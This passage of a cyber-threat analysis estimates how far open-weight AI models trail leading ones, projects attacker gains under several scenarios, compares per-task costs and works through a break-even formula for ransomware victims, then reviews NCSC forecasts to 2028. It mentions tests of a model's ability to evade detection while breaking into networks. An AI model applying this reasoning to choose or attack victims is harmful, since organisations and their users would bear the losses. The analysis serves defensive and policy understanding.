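
A ceiling on the best models would not immediately protect anyone from attackers who use older ones. AISI's time horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete, allow a rough estimate of how far behind open-weight models are. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind and the best models' horizon has been doubling every 4.7 months, an open-weight model's horizon is between 36% and 55% of the best model's today.

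| Best models over the next year | Growth in their horizon | Growth in open-weight models' horizon | Open-weight horizon as a share of the best, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability stays flat | None | 1.8 to 2.8 times | 100% |
| Recent trend continues | 5.9 times | 5.9 times | 36% to 55% |
| Progress is faster (doubling in about 2.9 months) | 17 times | 9 to 12 times | 19% to 39% |

The table assumes that a gap measured on tests also applies to horizons, and a longer horizon does not produce proportionally more successful attacks. But the table shows that attackers' tools would keep improving for several months after the best models stopped improving.

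If the models' ability stayed flat, novices and ordinary criminals would gain the most. During 2027 they would get roughly the same capability that vetted customers have now, without monitoring or refusals. States would gain less, because they already employ skilled attackers and can buy exploits or access to closed models. The attackers' advantage would then shrink as defenders repaired the flaws that these models can find, except on machines that nobody updates.

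If the recent trend continued, established criminal groups would probably gain the most. They already know how to choose victims and collect money, and each new model would reduce the skilled work each attack requires. Lawfare concluded in July that open-weight models could not run a whole campaign on request but already sped up experts' work. After another year of similar progress, models could give novices more of that help, at least against weakly defended networks. States could use their specialists for the hardest targets and leave routine intrusions to models.

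Faster progress would favour whoever could use the newest models, because open-weight models that trailed them by the same number of months would be further behind in ability. A state that developed, bought or stole access to a leading model could then reach targets that most criminals could not. Defenders with early access would also benefit. Novices would be more dangerous than they are today, since open-weight models would also improve faster than they have recently.

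Lower prices matter a great deal to a criminal who will accept any victim, but little to an intelligence service interested in one ministry. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair always solved. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could try about 45 times as many such tasks with the DeepSeek model for the same money.

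### Limits other than ability

Better models might change less than these projections suggest, because most attackers do not seem to lack technical ability. An attacker with a stolen password, for example, can log in without a zero-day. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that most successful attacks still rely on known vulnerabilities, weak login details and deceiving people. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*: attackers exploited a public-facing application, sent deceptive messages, misused a real account or exploited a remote-access service.

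Attackers also have to find a victim worth attacking, avoid detection long enough to do damage, and turn access into money. Haigh warned that models may already be able to break into some company networks on their own, but KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC expects such attacks to be detectable. Irregular's tests support this expectation, since GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection.

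Lower costs can overcome some of these limits without any gain in skill. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p, and is followed by a further cost F for negotiating and collecting the money, then a victim is worth attacking when the expected payment V is greater than

c/p + F.

Suppose that one attempt in 20 succeeds and that F, the cost of collecting the money, is $20,000. If each attempt takes $5,000 of skilled labour, the attacker needs victims who will pay more than $120,000. If each attempt instead cost $168, the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run against AISI's Zero Energy network, the threshold would fall to about $23,000 and many small organisations would become worth attacking. Even a free model would lower the threshold only to $20,000, because collecting the money would already be the main cost.

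Detection helps only if somebody responds, and small organisations often have nobody monitoring their systems. Larger ones may find it hard to automate their response. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers, because an automated action could break a system the business depends on. He expects AI-enabled attacks to grow and says automated defence may struggle to keep up.

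Attackers' reliance on old weaknesses may not limit the effects of stronger models for long either. If organisations respond to the autumn attacks by fixing weak passwords and taking forgotten systems offline, attackers will need software flaws more often, so the ability to find and exploit them will matter more. For now, that ability matters mainly to attackers who want a particular well-defended target, and cheap automation is the more immediate danger to everyone else.

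### The NCSC's outlook to 2028

In its annual review, published on 3 November, the NCSC expects AI mainly to help attackers do familiar things faster and on a larger scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals.

Its most specific forecast is that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical national infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of about 80% to 90%. Criminals could fulfil the forecast with malware that today's models can already write, and the AI would not have to cause the attack or make it succeed. The forecast could therefore come true even if models reached a ceiling in 2027.

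The NCSC also expects Russia, China and other states to use AI regularly in cyber operations by 2028. Fakti.bg's *Прогнозират AI атаки срещу критичната инфраструктура на Острова до 2028 г* reports that the agency handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026 and linked about 75% of them to states. State-linked attackers had the resources to reach important systems before the strongest current models existed.

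Outsiders can only partly check these forecasts. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the assessment of the threat to 2028 that accompanied the review, comes from a team that combines public and industry information with classified intelligence. The agency's earlier prediction that AI would make intrusions more efficient by 2027 fits what it reported in autumn 2026. But the NCSC both made the prediction and described the attacks, and it has not published monthly counts of AI-assisted incidents, which would show whether November was a brief surge or the start of a lasting increase.
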